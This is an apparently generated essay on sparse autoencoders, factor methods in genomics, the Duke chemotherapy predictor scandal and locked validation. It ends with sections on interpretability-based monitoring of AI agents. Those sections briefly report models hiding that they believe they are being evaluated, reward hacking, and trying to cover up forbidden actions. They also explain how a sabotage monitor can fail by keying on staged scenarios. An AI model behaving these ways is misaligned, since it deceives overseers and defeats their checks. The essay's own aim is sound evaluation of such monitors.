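If researchers ablate a feature by replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, they also delete everything the SAE failed to capture, and this loss may affect the output more than removing the feature does. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this by keeping x and adding only the change due to the feature.

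In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain what such edits test in models that predict gene activity from DNA. Removing a DNA element tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, while inserting it into random DNA tests whether it is sufficient. They recommend averaging over many random sequences so that the result doesn't depend on one context. For a language model, this would mean averaging the effect of steering over many unrelated prompts.

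An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret because networks are redundant. If two features carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though the network relies on them. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated all 4,065 features that were active in one layer of Geneformer, a model trained on single-cell data, but only one at a time. Learning what redundant features do would require ablating them in groups.

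An edit can also work when the decoder vector only partly overlaps with the direction that causes the effect. Suppose the later layers respond only to movement along a unit vector u, and the decoder vector d, also of length one, has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with u. Steering by α along d moves the activation vector by 0.3α along u. With α = 3.3, this has about the same effect as a full step along u, so d looks like the cause. But the edit also moves the activation vector by about 3.2 orthogonal to u. Such overlap may help explain why SAEs with partly random decoder vectors did nearly as well as trained ones at editing facts about cities. Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing the "short" feature disrupted the naming of first letters only because the feature's decoder vector contained a little of the "starts with S" direction.

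Comparing a chosen direction with random ones helps rule out the possibility that any direction would work as well. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how cells respond to gene silencing. In two of their three networks, reducing one layer's output to its strongest direction removed almost no accuracy. Using a random direction instead removed all of one network's accuracy and more than half of the other's. But few random directions overlap much with the real cause, so this control doesn't show that the chosen direction is exactly right. A stricter control would use other features that point in a similar direction.

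*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that features with similar representations are often similarly effective at steering, and that adding a feature's neighbours to the edit improves the result. Adding more features just because they rank high on a statistical test can make steering worse.

### Side effects and large edits

The part of an edit that doesn't lie along the real cause can have its own effects, which grow with α. A strong edit also produces activation vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training, so the model's behaviour indicates little about what the feature normally does. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that standard steering methods often make a model break down at high strength. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do SAE research, lists degenerate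 text, drift from the instructions and collapsed formatting as failures a good edit must avoid.

It therefore matters how strong an edit has to be before it works. If a feature normally reaches an activity of 10 and steering works only at 100, the result is weak evidence about the feature's usual role. Researchers should report the effect at a range of strengths, including the feature's normal level, and some measure of damage to unrelated abilities.

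Evidence is stronger when a feature's response to the input and its effect on the output agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) measured both in a driving model. The researchers edited camera images by turning a green traffic light red or by adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which SAE features changed. They then raised those features directly. Features that had become more active after an edit also tended to increase braking when raised. The researchers had chosen the features for their response to images, so they hadn't selected them for their effect on braking. Overlap with another direction could still explain some of the effect, but it would have to explain the response to the input as well.

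### An SAE on data with known causes

Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated gene-expression data with known causes. Each cell starts with the levels of 100 hidden programs, which stand for processes in the cell. The simulation adds one of three batch effects, then switches programs on or off according to which of 40 cell types the cell belongs to. Each program is on in about 30% of the types. The level of each of 20,000 genes is the sum of the resulting levels of the programs that affect it, about ten on average.

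Schuster then trained an autoencoder to compress the 20,000 gene levels into 150 numbers, and trained SAEs on these numbers. The table shows the best correlation between a learned factor and each kind of hidden variable.

| Hidden variable | PCA | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program after switching by cell type | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Program after the batch effect only | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
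| Original program | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Batch effect | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.65 |

The SAE was good at recovering the variables closest to the data, but much worse than ICA at recovering the original programs. Its small lead over PCA in the first row is not very impressive, because the best match was chosen from thousands of SAE features. Schuster concludes that SAEs have no advantage over simple baselines at recovering known variables, and sees their value in finding unknown features and in steering.

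Any method would struggle to recover the original programs. A program that is off in a cell does not affect that cell's genes, so the best estimate of its original level there is the program's average. For a program that is on in 30% of cells, this estimate captures 30% of the variance, which gives a correlation of √0.3, or about 0.55. ICA's 0.50 is therefore close to the limit for a typical program. A feature that follows the switched program perfectly does far worse, because most of its variation comes from the switching. For the 50th program, which has an average level of 55, its correlation with the original would be below 0.1. We would therefore expect a low score like the SAE's from features that describe the data well. But ICA did better on the same autoencoder, so the SAE failed to recover information that was available.

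Larger autoencoders reconstructed gene expression more accurately, but their compressed representations seemed to contain less information about the causes furthest from the data.

Schuster also steered a model of real bone marrow cells. The SAE had 10,000 features for activation vectors with only 20 coordinates. Schuster found 44 features whose activity rose as stem cells matured into red blood cells, and chose the one that moved stem cells furthest towards mature cells when raised to its maximum. Raising this feature in four cell types changed the model's predicted activity for genes involved in processes such as oxygen transport. In natural killer cells, which are immune cells, the affected genes also included genes for killing other cells.

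This shows that the feature can steer the model, but Schuster had selected it partly for that ability. In only 20 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.22, so many other features would also move cells somewhat towards red blood cells. The steering also changed only the model's predictions, and no one has shown that an equivalent change in a real stem cell would make it mature.

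### Which genes drive a feature?

Single-cell models have a practical advantage for this research because their inputs are named genes. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, used this to find what activates a feature. They took the ten cells in which a feature was most active and paired each with the three most similar cells in which it was inactive. Then they replaced the level of one gene at a time with its level in the paired cell, and recorded how far the feature's activity fell.

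This is better than comparing average gene levels in active and inactive cells, because a gene can be higher in the active cells without affecting the feature. But it can miss redundant genes, since replacing one may have no effect while the other is still high. It also shows only what causes the feature's activity, not how the feature affects the model.

In a blinded comparison, an immunologist found SAE features easier to interpret than single neurons. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an enrichment test.

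### Geneformer and scGPT

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared SAE features with the effects of silencing genes in real cells. The study used two models, Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on about 30 million cells. In both models, each token is a gene. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by expression, while scGPT receives them with their expression levels.

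Kendiukhov trained TopK SAEs on every layer, with four times as many features as coordinates and 32 active features per token. The Geneformer SAEs used 2,000 unaltered cells from the K562 leukaemia cell line. To label each feature, Kendiukhov used five databases to run enrichment tests on the 20 genes for which it was most active. About 52% of the Geneformer features had at least one significant match, compared with 31% for scGPT. One feature's top genes, for example, were all involved in cell division.

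Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's logits, the raw scores behind its predictions. For the median feature, the average change was 2.36 times as large for genes that matched the feature's label as for all other genes. For 6 of the 50 features, it was more than 10 times as large.

These ratios look like good evidence that the features are specific, but they have three weaknesses:

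- The labels come from the genes on which a feature is most active, and zeroing the feature directly affects only the tokens on which it is active. Even a feature with a random decoder vector might affect its own genes most. A fair baseline would keep the feature's activities and randomize its decoder vector.
- Increases and decreases cancel in the averages. If one unrelated gene changes by +0.1 and another by −0.1, the average is zero, although the edit disturbed both.
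- A ratio can be large because the bottom number is tiny. The top feature had a ratio of 114.5, but it changed its own genes by only 0.208. Another feature had a ratio of 7.6 and changed unrelated genes by 0.367.

For scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so ablation affected the labelled genes no more than the others. But Kendiukhov hadn't saved the expression levels and instead gave the model a level of 1 for every gene, which is unlike any real cell. The result is therefore weak evidence about scGPT's features.

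### Three of 48 regulators

For the main test, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells in which biologists had silenced one of 100 genes, with 20 cells per gene. Silencing a gene changed the activity of at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, and changed 2.5 features on average.

Of the 100 genes, 48 encode regulators with known targets. If a feature represents what a regulator does, it should respond when the regulator is silenced, and its top genes should include the regulator's targets. Both were true for only 3 of the 48 (6%). Kendiukhov had set 30% as the criterion for success.

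One possible reason was that the SAE had learned from only one type of cell. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung. At the best of the four layers tested, 5 of the 48 regulators passed, none of which were among the original three.

Even these few successes may be due to chance. Suppose a regulator has 10 known targets among 5,000 genes. A feature's top 20 genes would then include at least one target by chance about 4% of the time, and a single match would be significant at a 5% threshold without further correction. With 2.5 responding features per regulator, about 10% of the regulators would pass by chance, as many as in the better of the two results. This is only an illustration, since the real numbers of targets vary, but the study gives no chance rate. If both sets of regulators were random, there would also be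 a 71% chance that they had none in common.

The 92% figure also needs a baseline. To get one, Kendiukhov could treat groups of 20 unaltered cells as if a gene had been silenced in them, and count how often a feature seems to respond.

### Is the SAE, the model or the test at fault?

Kendiukhov concludes that the problem lies in the model, because Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. Kendiukhov rules out the SAE as the problem because more varied training cells barely helped.

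These results don't show that Geneformer's activations lack information about regulators' targets. The two sets of SAEs had the same design, width and number of active features, and neither was trained on cells with silenced genes, so both dictionaries may lack patterns that occur only after silencing. The original SAE also left about 18% of the variance in layer 11 unexplained. In Schuster's simulation, an SAE failed to isolate causes that ICA could partly recover. To test whether Geneformer's activations contain the information, researchers could train a simple classifier directly on them. If the classifier could identify a regulator's targets and the SAE features couldn't, the SAE would be the source of the failure.

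Other evidence also suggests that such models capture little about regulation. Kendiukhov's companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), examined the attention weights, which determine how much each gene's token draws on the others. Simple properties of individual genes did better than these weights, and adding the weights to those properties brought no improvement. *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) introduces a newer model that ranks known regulatory links only 1.17 to 1.27 times as well as random ordering. In one test, scGPT predicted the effects of altering genes with only about 1% less error than a baseline that uses the mean.

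But poor predictions don't always mean that the underlying model is poor. Zhang and colleagues studied systems in which a second network, trained on silencing data, turns a single-cell model's output into predictions. These systems scored about as well as a simple linear method and did badly on genes whose effects were unlike any in the training data. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the second network, because accuracy declined in the same way with three different single-cell models.

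The choice of layer can also hide information. In *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), altering genes caused shifts inside another model, scFoundation, and these shifts had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 with the measured changes in expression. The best layer was the 6th, 10th or 12th, depending on how long the cells had been stimulated. Kendiukhov tried four layers with the mixed SAEs, but only layer 11 with the original one.

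The test itself seems to me the weakest part. The list of known targets is incomplete, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and some listed targets may not respond in leukaemia cells. All 42 methods in the benchmark by Saelens and colleagues scored poorly on human data, which shows how much a bad reference can matter.

The test also doesn't quite measure what the model has learned about causes. Geneformer received cells that had already responded to the silencing, so the changes in the target genes were part of its input. A model that had learned nothing about causes could pass if its features happened to match the regulators' target sets, and one that had learned what each regulator does could fail if its features were organized by pathway. A more direct test would be to lower a regulator in the input for an unaltered cell, see which other genes the model then predicts differently, and compare these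 with the genes that change in real silenced cells.

As a simpler check that needs no model, researchers could take the genes whose measured levels changed most after each regulator was silenced and test them for that regulator's known targets in the same way. If only 3 of 48 regulators passed this test too, the low score would reflect the data or the list of targets, and no SAE or model could be expected to do much better.

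## Are factors useful even if they are not unique?

A factor can help a doctor predict a relapse or give a biologist an idea for an experiment even if it matches no known regulator and a second run fails to find it. On the pragmatic view, a factorization doesn't have to be the true one as long as it works better than the alternatives for some task.

For prediction, algebra partly supports this view. Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk as a weighted sum of factor activities, wᵀz. If another run replaces D with DQ and z with Q⁻¹z, the doctor can replace the weights w with Qᵀw and get

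(Qᵀw)ᵀ(Q⁻¹z) = wᵀz

which is the same prediction for every patient. Only the explanation changes, since the weight may fall on one factor in one version and on five in the other. But this holds only for a predictor that can use all the factors. A predictor built on a single factor can lose its signal when a new run mixes that factor with others, and so can one built on a single SAE feature.

### Three uses and what each has to prove

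Biologists who use factors to generate hypotheses will test those hypotheses anyway. A meaningless factor leads to a wasted experiment, so the method is useful if it produces more discoveries for the same money than other ways of choosing experiments. Disagreement between runs does little harm and may even help, because another run can lead to new hypotheses.

Showing that factors predict an outcome requires testing them on new cases and comparing them with the simplest method that could do the same job. The comparison is needed because even randomly chosen genes can predict breast cancer survival better than chance.

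Supporting a clinical or safety decision takes more than accurate prediction. Suppose fast-growing breast tumours are more dangerous, but two drugs work equally well against them. A signature that measures growth would predict survival without helping doctors choose between the drugs. A mistake at this stage also harms patients instead of wasting an experiment. Researchers therefore have to show that the procedure in use is the one they tested, and that people who act on its results do better than people who don't.

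### Borrowing factors from a large collection

Rare diseases are a good case for the pragmatic view because researchers may never have enough patients to learn reliable factors from their data. A table with 40 patients has at most 40 independent columns, so 40 factors can reproduce it perfectly, including the noise.

In 2019, Taroni and colleagues got around this with MultiPLIER, which learns its factors elsewhere. They used a factorization method called PLIER, which favours metagenes that resemble combinations of a few known gene sets. They trained it on recount2, a public collection of tens of thousands of RNA-sequencing samples from many tissues and conditions. Then they kept the dictionary D and estimated only the activities in the small dataset, in effect by finding, for each patient, the z that minimizes

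‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖²

where λ discourages extreme activities. Each patient has thousands of gene measurements with which to estimate far fewer activities, so the number of patients no longer limits the number of factors. Comparing groups of patients still takes enough people in each group.

According to the review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Rare Diseases*, Taroni and colleagues applied the model to lupus and three forms of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The model described the biological processes in these diseases, including those related to severity, better than models trained on the disease datasets themselves. It also found signals shared across tissues in the same disease. *Integrating public data* describes a later project that used the same factors to represent both gene–trait associations and the effects of drugs on gene activity, so that researchers could compare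 traits with drugs.

None of this requires the recount2 factors to be the only possible ones. But a fixed dictionary can describe only combinations of its columns. If a rare disease involves a process that hardly occurs in the public samples, MultiPLIER will miss it or spread it over unrelated factors, and the preference for known gene sets could make this worse. A large reconstruction error for the new patients would be a warning sign, though noise and differences between laboratories could also cause a large error.

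MultiPLIER succeeded with broad training data, but O'Neill and colleagues found that SAEs trained on medical text explain medical activations better than general SAEs do. The amount of specialist data probably explains the difference, because they had a large medical corpus, whereas a rare-disease study may have a few dozen patients.

### The Duke chemotherapy predictors

In 2006, Potti and colleagues at Duke University reported that gene expression could predict which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. They started with the NCI60, a panel of cell lines grown from nine types of human tumour. For each drug, they chose the most sensitive and most resistant lines and selected the genes that differed most between the two groups. They then used software to combine these genes into metagenes and classify patients' tumours.

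Public data cover the panel's response to every chemotherapy drug in use, so the approach seemed to offer a test for each one. It attracted a lot of attention, including 212 citations by August 2009. A later study suggested that choosing between two drug combinations this way could have raised response rates from 44% to 70%. The signatures also looked plausible. For example, the one for cisplatin contained DNA repair genes, and tumours can resist cisplatin by repairing their DNA.

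Baggerly and Coombes, two statisticians at a cancer centre whose doctors wanted to use the method, tried to reproduce it. In 2007, they and a colleague reported a problem with the test for doxorubicin. Potti and colleagues had reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients, but the public data they cited showed nearly the reverse, with 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Potti's group at Duke replied that their labels were accurate and their approach was "reproducible and robust".

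To settle the matter, Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, had to reconstruct the Duke group's analysis. The Duke group had posted a table without gene or sample names. Baggerly and Coombes compared every row with every row of the public NCI60 data and found a perfect match for all 8,958 genes, which revealed the cell lines used for training. The training labels in the file were reversed. The "sensitive" group included NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant" (adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin).

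Suppose 50 of 100 patients would respond to a drug, and a signature correctly classifies 80% of responders and 80% of non-responders. It would recommend the drug to 40 responders and 10 non-responders. If the two labels were swapped, it would recommend the drug to 10 responders and 40 non-responders, so only 20% of the treated patients would respond, compared with 50% if doctors ignored the signature. Swapping the labels in both the training and test data wouldn't change the reported accuracy.

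The test data also contained duplicates. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, with 60 appearing once, 14 twice, 6 three times and 4 four times. Some copies had conflicting labels. One sample was labelled sensitive once and resistant three times, so no predictor could have classified all four copies correctly. When Baggerly and Coombes clustered the samples by the genes in the signature, responders and non-responders did not clearly separate.

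Meanwhile, between October 2007 and April 2008, Duke started three trials in which the predictors determined the chemotherapy that patients with lung or breast cancer received. In July 2010, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics researchers wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute to express concern. Duke ended the trials that year, and journals retracted several of the papers. In 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had included false data in published work, though he did not admit doing so.

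A mislabelled table would have ruined a predictor based on single genes too, so the metagenes were hardly the problem. But a doctor may know whether a high value for a single gene is good or bad news, whereas nobody has such an intuition about a weighted sum of 50 genes. Baggerly and Coombes argue that this makes simple errors harder to notice. Poor documentation, which was common at the time, then makes them nearly impossible to find. They cite a survey of 18 quantitative papers in *Nature Genetics*, 10 of which other researchers could not have reproduced even in principle.

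### Locking the procedure before the test

The National Cancer Institute asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, how such tests should move from the laboratory to patients. The resulting report, *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), calls for two separate stages.

During discovery, researchers may try whatever they like. They must then define the test completely, including the measurements, every step of the calculation and the intended use, and lock it down. They apply the locked test to samples that played no part in building it, ideally without seeing the patients' outcomes until they have the test results. They should also release the data, the code and the information about how each sample was handled. A certified clinical laboratory then validates the test before researchers run a trial to find out whether using it helps patients. If they make a substantive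 change during the trial, they may have to start again.

Each rule would have made the Duke errors easier to catch. If the outcomes had been held separately, a predictor trained on swapped labels would have gotten them systematically wrong. Anyone with the documented samples could have spotted the duplicates in minutes. Independent samples also protect against dishonesty, as long as the researchers who built the test don't control the labels.

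The Institute of Medicine also explains why these tests need stricter checks than a test for one protein. Doctors measure the protein HER2 in breast cancer because they understand its role in the disease, but a set of genes chosen by an algorithm often has no clear biological rationale. A researcher who doesn't claim to have found the true factors therefore has to rely more on validation. Validation is difficult but possible. The committee reviewed several tests that had reached clinical use, and its case studies included six commercial ones, such as Oncotype DX for breast cancer.

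### SAEs against simpler methods

SAEs have had mixed results in tests of their usefulness. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) reviews two large comparisons from 2025, and SAEs performed poorly in both.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token. They trained a linear probe on these activations and another classifier on the SAE's features. The SAE classifier did not beat the probe, whether the data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

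It isn't surprising that the probe does well with plenty of data. If a probe scores a text by wᵀx, its score splits into two parts:

wᵀx = wᵀx̂ + wᵀ(x − x̂)

The SAE classifier loses any information about the concept in the error x − x̂, because the SAE's features determine only the reconstruction x̂. SAEs had a better chance with scarce data. If a dictionary already has a feature for the concept, a few labelled examples might be enough to find it, whereas a probe has to fit thousands of weights. Their failure in that setting is therefore stronger evidence against SAEs.

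The other comparison, AxBench by Wu and colleagues, used 500 concepts and the smaller Gemma-2-2B. It tested how well different methods could tell apart texts generated with and without each concept. Four simple methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, did better than the SAE.

AxBench also tested steering. A typical task was to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge while answering an unrelated question. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent, addressed the question and included the concept. To steer with the SAE, the researchers raised the feature that best predicted the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and training the model further on answers that contained it both worked better.

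Prompting has an advantage here because developers train language models to follow instructions. It would be less useful for changing something the model doesn't do on request, such as suspecting that it is being tested. But simple methods can be more effective there too. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cites Anthropic's work on such suspicions in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple activation steering worked better than complex methods.

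Google DeepMind's team also had negative results with SAEs. In 2025, it found that linear probes on the activations worked better than classifiers built on SAE features for detecting harmful requests when the kinds of request were unfamiliar. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. By December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a wider move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems with measurable solutions.

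### Searching for concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues don't dispute these results, but they point out that the researchers knew the concept in advance in every task. A probe needs labelled examples of happy tweets, so someone must first decide to look for happiness. An SAE needs no labels and produces a list of candidate concepts, which a probe can't do.

They describe two uses of such a list. Movva and colleagues searched SAE features for concepts that predict how many people click on a news headline, or the party of a speaker in the US Congress. The features included questions about how to do something, references to protests, and criticism of Congress for doing nothing. Lindsey and colleagues used similar features to study which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or after it writes the first line of a poem.

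The distinction between known and unknown concepts is useful but not strict. Peng and colleagues also mention increasingly good results for SAEs on known concepts, particularly when cost matters. Discovery needs its own standard of proof, because searching thousands of features for a link with click rates raises the same multiple-testing problem as comparing factors with a database of gene sets. The researcher should therefore retest the best 20 features, say, on new headlines, with a threshold corrected for 20 tests. A fair comparison would also include candidates from a cheaper source, such as a language model that reads a sample of headlines and suggests what makes people click.

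Instability matters less for this use, because researchers test the concept rather than the feature on new headlines. If "criticizes Congress for inaction" predicts the speaker's party in new speeches, it doesn't matter that another SAE would have split the concept in two.

An SAE can give an auditor leads, but it can't show that a model is free of a problem. If an auditor searches an SAE for signs of deception and finds none, the SAE may be too narrow to include the concept, absorption may have hidden part of it, or an SAE trained with a different seed might have included it.

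### Priorities in 2026

Researchers are still developing SAEs. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work on a new version that Anthropic fellows call turn-averaged. But some of the most useful recent tools don't produce a dictionary of features.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of feature activities with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, V, turns an activation vector into a description, and a second copy, R, turns the description back into a vector. Training makes the error

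‖x − R(V(x))‖²

as small as possible. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines.

Describing a vector in text avoids having to name features, but it doesn't give a unique answer either. Many descriptions could lead to the same vector, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective directly makes the descriptions faithful, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. They justify the tool mainly by what it helps people find, as a pragmatist would.

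Probes also have a practical use. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and trains probes to detect it in real time. Reward hacking is a known concept, so the 2025 comparisons would also favour a probe here.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction. Its main goal had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research on how models think.

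Part of the reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team also sees a more urgent need, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved, including by trying to cover up forbidden actions. The company now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

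The change doesn't show that a full decomposition is impossible, because a team can postpone a goal it still considers achievable. But it raises the standard of evidence, because people use monitors to make decisions. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### What would a locked test of a monitor look like?

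The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitors have to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and plans that nobody approved, and that researchers poorly understand how well many of the techniques work. Suppose a company wants to use five SAE features to detect sabotage by an AI agent. The rules for clinical tests apply fairly directly to this monitor.

The company would first write down the exact version of the model, the layer, the SAE's weights, the five features, the rule that combines their activities over a conversation, and the alarm threshold. It would also state what counts as sabotage and what happens after an alarm. None of this may change afterward. The locked monitor doesn't need a unique dictionary, because it always uses the same copy. But if the company retrains the SAE, the five features may no longer exist, and if it trains the model further, the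 old features may respond differently. The company would need to test the monitor again after either change.

A separate group would then collect the test conversations and keep the labels to itself until the company had submitted its scores. The number of conversations needed depends on how rare sabotage is. Suppose it occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and the monitor catches 90% of cases but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If it flagged only 0.01% of harmless conversations, nearly half of all alarms would be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is that low, the group would need about 30,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

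Examples of sabotage are much harder to get. If the monitor catches all of 30 independent cases, the group can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar cases. But if the 30 are variations on five basic scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than five independent cases, which would lower the 90% to about 55%. The Duke test set had the most obvious version of this problem because it contained exact copies.

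Because real sabotage is rare, most examples of it would have to come from staged scenarios, which creates something like a batch effect. Models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found. If every example of sabotage is staged and every harmless conversation comes from ordinary use, a monitor could get a perfect score by detecting this recognition instead of sabotage. It would then miss sabotage in real use. The test set therefore needs staged scenarios in which the agent behaves well, and as many real incidents as the group can find.

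The group should run a linear probe and a monitor that reads only the agent's text on the same conversations. Given the 2025 comparisons, nobody should assume that the five features will beat the probe. The features might still be worth using if their descriptions help people judge an alarm. The company could test this by randomly assigning alarms to reviewers who see the descriptions and reviewers who don't, then comparing how often the two sets of reviewers make the right decision.
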